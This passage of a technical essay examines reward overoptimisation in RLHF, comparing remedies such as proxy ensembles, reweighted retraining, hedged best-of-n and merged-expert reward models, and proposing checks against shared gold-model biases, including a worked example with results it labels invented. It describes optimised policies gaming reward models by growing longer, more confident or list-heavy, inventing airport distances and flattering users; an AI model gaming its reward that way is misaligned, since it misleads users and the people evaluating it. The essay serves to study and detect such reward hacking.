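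The flips can't fully explain the result, since the win rates were almost as good without them. The design also left some errors that the proxies had in common. All five shared a pretrained model, a size and a training set, and any mistake that came from these would have lowered the gold score unless the gold model made it too. Ensembles succeeded despite this, which is evidence in their favour.

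The design leaves out a human bias, such as a taste for confident wording, that the gold model and all five proxies have learned. Such a bias creates no disagreement between the proxies for the remedy to penalise, and the gold model scores the resulting policy as better.

In one example from Coste and colleagues, a PPO policy trained on a single proxy was asked for the closest airport to Seattle and kept repeating that Seattle-Tacoma is "a major hub". They describe the ensemble policies' answers, which avoided the repetition, as strong. But the worst-case policy put the airport 43 miles away and the variance-penalised policy put it about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. One prompt proves little, but a gold model could easily miss fluent inventions like these.

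The ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human labels helped, but all their members still rewarded some of the same flaws in responses. This finding is compatible with the gold model experiment, which supports using ensembles against errors that vary between training runs. The human-label experiment shows that other errors remain after ensembling reduces those.

### Three later remedies

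The same reasoning applies to remedies unrelated to disagreement, such as the reweighted retraining of Ackermann and colleagues, which targets extrapolation error. It weights each pair of responses by the probability that the current policy would write both, divided by the probability that the initial policy would. With an 8B Skywork gold model and a 1B policy writing summaries, the method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 63% for ordinary PPO to 74%.

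Reweighting accounts for less of that gain than one might expect. Raw weights vary enormously, so the researchers raised them to the power 0.001. With that exponent, even a pair that the current policy was e¹⁰⁰ times more likely to write than the initial policy would have a weight within about 10% of normal. They also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the previous stage's policy instead of the initial one. In a test with one seed per method, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. Retraining the proxy once as well raised it to 68.6%, and retraining it a second time raised it to 71.7%. The result is therefore weaker evidence about extrapolation error than the headline improvement suggests.

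Extrapolation error also occurs with human labels, so there is reason to expect some benefit from retraining the proxy on them. But a proxy that better predicts labels on the policy's current responses also better predicts the labellers' biases. If labellers overrate long summaries, retraining can make the proxy predict their ratings more accurately without making its preference for length any less harmful to optimize for.

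Khalaf and colleagues leave the proxy as it is and limit how hard the policy selects on it. One of their methods, soft best-of-n, draws n responses and picks among them at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × proxy score). A small λ makes the choice nearly random, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the setting at which the true reward peaks. For ordinary best-of-n, it solves

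∫ r(u) (1 + n ln u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

where u is a response's percentile by proxy score, from 0 to 1, and r(u) is the average true reward at that percentile. The factor 1 + n ln u is positive only above u = exp(−1/n), which is roughly the top 1/n of responses. Increasing n shifts probability from the responses below that point to those above it, and the integral is zero when the shift no longer raises the true reward.

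HedgeTune needs true scores to find the peak, and in the experiment with trained proxies, those scores came from the 7B AlpacaFarm gold model. HedgeTune therefore can't protect against errors that the proxy and gold model share. In the earlier example, where people prefer answers of typical length but both models reward extra length, HedgeTune would choose the largest n available, even though the answers best matched what people wanted at an n of about 60.

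Hedging is easier to transfer than most remedies because human ratings could replace the gold scores in its calibration. Khalaf and colleagues scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, far more than people could rate. But a rough calibration may be good enough, because the true reward changes little near its peak.

The third remedy gets some of the benefit of an ensemble from a single network. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) copy parts of a language model's layers into eight "experts" and train them together on preference data. One expert is always active, and a router chooses two, four or six of the other seven for each token. They then average the experts' weights into one ordinary proxy, with the always-active expert counting for 75% of the average. They suggest that this can reduce errors that differ between experts, but note that ensembles and weight averaging remain vulnerable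 when models share biases.

Their gold model is a 13B LLaMA 2 reward model trained on the same human comparisons as the proxies. Unlike the usual gold model, it doesn't label the proxies' training data. The proxies therefore learn from real human labels, including any biases in them, but the gold model learns the same biases. Because both train on the same limited sample, the gold model may also share some of the proxies' finite-label error.

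| Remedy | Error it is meant to reduce | Gold model | Proxy's labels | Other judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensembles, Coste and colleagues | Errors that vary with the seed | 7B, AlpacaFarm | Gold model | None |
| Reweighted retraining, Ackermann and colleagues | Extrapolation error | 8B, Skywork | Gold model | GPT-4.1 Nano in a separate run, where it also supplied the labels |
| Hedging, Khalaf and colleagues | None, since it limits selection instead | 7B, AlpacaFarm | Gold model | None in the main experiments |
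| Merged experts, Fu and Xue | Errors that vary between experts | 13B, LLaMA 2 | People | GPT-4.1 Nano |

### Rescoring with an unrelated gold model

The check that takes the least compute is to rescore the finished policies' responses with a second gold model that comes from a different pretraining run and was trained on different comparisons. It needs no new training. If the remedy's advantage shrinks a lot, part of that advantage may have depended on quirks of the original gold model.

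Fu and Xue's merged proxy with four routed experts generally led to higher gold scores than an ensemble that averages four proxies. But when GPT-4.1 Nano compared the resulting policies' responses, the ensemble's policy did slightly better, winning 17% of comparisons, losing 12% and tying the rest.

In Ackermann and colleagues' GPT-4.1 Nano run, the win rate rose from 57% with PPO to 70% with their full method, so the method evidently works with more than one labeller. But the run doesn't show whether responses optimised for the Skywork model would also score highly with another judge. To test that, they would have had to give those same responses to GPT-4.1 Nano.

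The advantage may shrink under the new judge only because that judge is noisier, so a smaller advantage doesn't always mean that the original gold model was wrong. A judge that reverses a quarter of its verdicts at random will measure a true win rate of 64% as 57%. If the advantage remains, the two gold models may still share a bias, even if different companies built them.

### Asking people, or checking the answers

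Having people judge every point on a gold curve is too expensive, but they can judge the most optimised responses, where the errors are likely to be largest. About 400 comparisons are enough to estimate a win rate to within five percentage points, and would cost around $120 at the price AlpacaFarm paid its crowdworkers. For comparison, Coste and colleagues used about 700 hours on A100 GPUs to generate and score their best-of-12,500 samples.

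Evaluators should compare the policy trained with the remedy against both the starting policy and the policy trained without the remedy. The policy trained without it is easy to beat if optimisation has reduced it to repeating itself. In Fu and Xue's experiments, the strongest merged proxy's policy won 36% of comparisons against an ordinary proxy's policy and lost 21%. Against the model that training started from, it also won 36% but lost 29%.

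Human judges can reveal a preference that the gold model has and people lack. They won't reveal a bias they share with the gold model, so it helps if they have more time, expertise or reference material than the original labellers. For example, a judge who looks up the distance to an airport will notice if a response made it up. Tasks with known answers don't need a judge, but they cover only part of what people ask for. A policy might learn to be accurate on mathematics and still flatter users who ask for advice.

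### Tracking what the policy does

Features such as length, the share of answers with lists, stated confidence and agreement with the user are easy to measure throughout optimisation. If a remedy stops the gold score from falling but answers keep getting longer, the policy may be exploiting a preference that the gold model shares with the proxy. These measurements don't show whether the longer answers are better, and they miss features that nobody tracks.

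Measuring these features in the optimised policy's own responses matters. *Reward Bias Substitution* finds that after a remedy removes one bias from a reward model, such as a preference for length, optimisation can produce a different one. In the main experiment, the researchers trained a 3B Llama policy against an 8B Skywork reward model with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, using four seeds at each setting.

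| Measurement | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. On those two measures alone, it would have looked like a success. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their pre-training levels, so the penalty caused the damage to both.

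A simplified version of the paper's mathematics shows why a test on ordinary responses can miss this. Suppose a reward model adds up length, confidence and accuracy, each measured in standard deviations, and people care only about accuracy. The remedy deletes length from the sum. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each response's initial probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If the features are normally distributed, this policy raises each feature's average by the feature's covariance with the reward, divided by β. Deleting length therefore lowers each average by the feature's covariance with length, divided by β. The table compares two starting policies with β = 1.

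| Feature | Correlation with length, policy A | Change after the remedy, policy A | Correlation with length, policy B | Change after the remedy, policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Confidence | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 |

Policy A's longer answers contain more hedging and more facts, so discouraging length also discourages both. Policy B's longer answers tend to ramble, so discouraging length improves the policy. A test on a fixed set of responses gives the same result for both policies because it uses the same reward model and responses. It shows that the score no longer depends on length and that its dependence on confidence hasn't changed.

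*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no measure computed only on a fixed test set can reliably distinguish these outcomes, even if it includes the true reward of every test response. If the test responses come from the starting policy and β is known, researchers can partly get around this by reweighting the responses to imitate the optimised policy, but the reweighting becomes unreliable when the optimised policy produces responses that the starting policy almost never would. Researchers can distinguish the outcomes by measuring the true reward and the other biases on responses from the optimised policies.

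The paper's definition of redirection includes any change in another bias, even a decrease. The other bias decreases in the example used for the proof. A result labeled "bias substitution" should therefore be reported with the direction of the change and its effect on quality.

Even a correction for length can pass a test and still leave a length bias. The researchers re-examined a published correction that subtracts the part of a reward model's score that length predicts. Over a whole benchmark, it reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts four of the five models now favoured shorter answers. For three of those four, the correlation was stronger than the original one. The paper also surveys 30 published remedies, and none came with enough evidence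 to show that it had removed one bias without introducing or worsening another.

A gold curve uses the optimised policy's own responses, so it avoids the problem with fixed test sets. But it would still have missed the harm in the Llama experiment if the gold model had rewarded confident answers enough to outweigh the lost accuracy. The trivia questions revealed the harm because they had known answers.

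### Adding labels

The last check is to repeat the experiment with more gold labels, keeping the proxy's size and the amount of optimisation the same. If the remedy's advantage disappears, it was mainly compensating for finite-label error. The remedy may still be useful to a developer with few human labels, who can compare its cost with the cost of collecting more. For ensembles, that cost includes extra scoring time. Fu and Xue found that scoring with four proxies took four times as long as scoring with one.

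If a remedy's advantage persists as the number of labels grows, the remedy probably also reduces capacity or extrapolation error, which matters more to a developer who already has plenty of labels. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles still helped at every dataset size they tried, up to 46,000 comparisons. But a quarter of those labels were wrong, so the largest dataset held at most as much information as about 8,700 clean comparisons. Their main experiment is more informative because its 46,000 labels were clean, and the ensembles kept most of their advantage there. The advantage also persisted with larger proxies. With noisy labels and proxies of 1.3 billion parameters, variance-penalised scoring won 74% of best-of-n comparisons against single proxies, up from 58% at 44 million.

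Collecting more labels from the same gold model does not help detect the errors it shares with the proxy, so a remedy can look unnecessary in cases where both models are wrong in the same way.

### A worked verdict

Suppose a team uses an 8B reward model as the gold model and trains five 1B proxies from the same family on 20,000 gold labels, a quarter of them flipped. The team then optimises a policy with PPO against the ensemble's variance-penalised score. The gold model scores this policy's responses above those of a policy trained on a single proxy 64% of the time, and above the starting policy's 76% of the time. The gold score also no longer falls. The team then runs the checks.

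| Check | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Second gold model, ensemble against single proxy | Ensemble wins 57% |
| 400 human comparisons, ensemble against single proxy | Ensemble wins 53%, give or take 5 points |
| 400 human comparisons, ensemble against starting policy | Ensemble wins 51%, give or take 5 points |
| Share of answers that are lists | 10% at the start, 49% with a single proxy, 46% with the ensemble |
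| 160,000 clean gold labels, ensemble against single proxy | Gold model prefers the ensemble 52% of the time |

The drop from 64% to 57% isn't a concern, because a judge that errs at random a quarter of the time would produce it. The 53% from people isn't a concern either, because its margin of error includes 57%. The ensemble may be better than a single proxy, but these comparisons can't rule out that it makes no difference to people.

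Random errors don't explain the comparison with the starting policy as easily. At the same rate, they would lower the gold model's 76% only to 63%, still well above the range that the human comparisons allow. The gold model is evidently rewarding something that these judges don't value, and lists are an obvious candidate. The ensemble hardly reduced the use of lists, as we would expect if all five proxies reward them.

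Extra labels almost eliminated the ensemble's advantage, so the ensemble was mostly correcting error from having a limited number of labels. A developer with a small, noisy set of human labels could reasonably use one and hope for a modest improvement. The flat gold curve is no reason to train for longer. The team should ask people to compare earlier versions of the policy with the starting one, and stop at the version they prefer. It should also have them judge the same answers with and without lists, to find out whether the lists are to blame.
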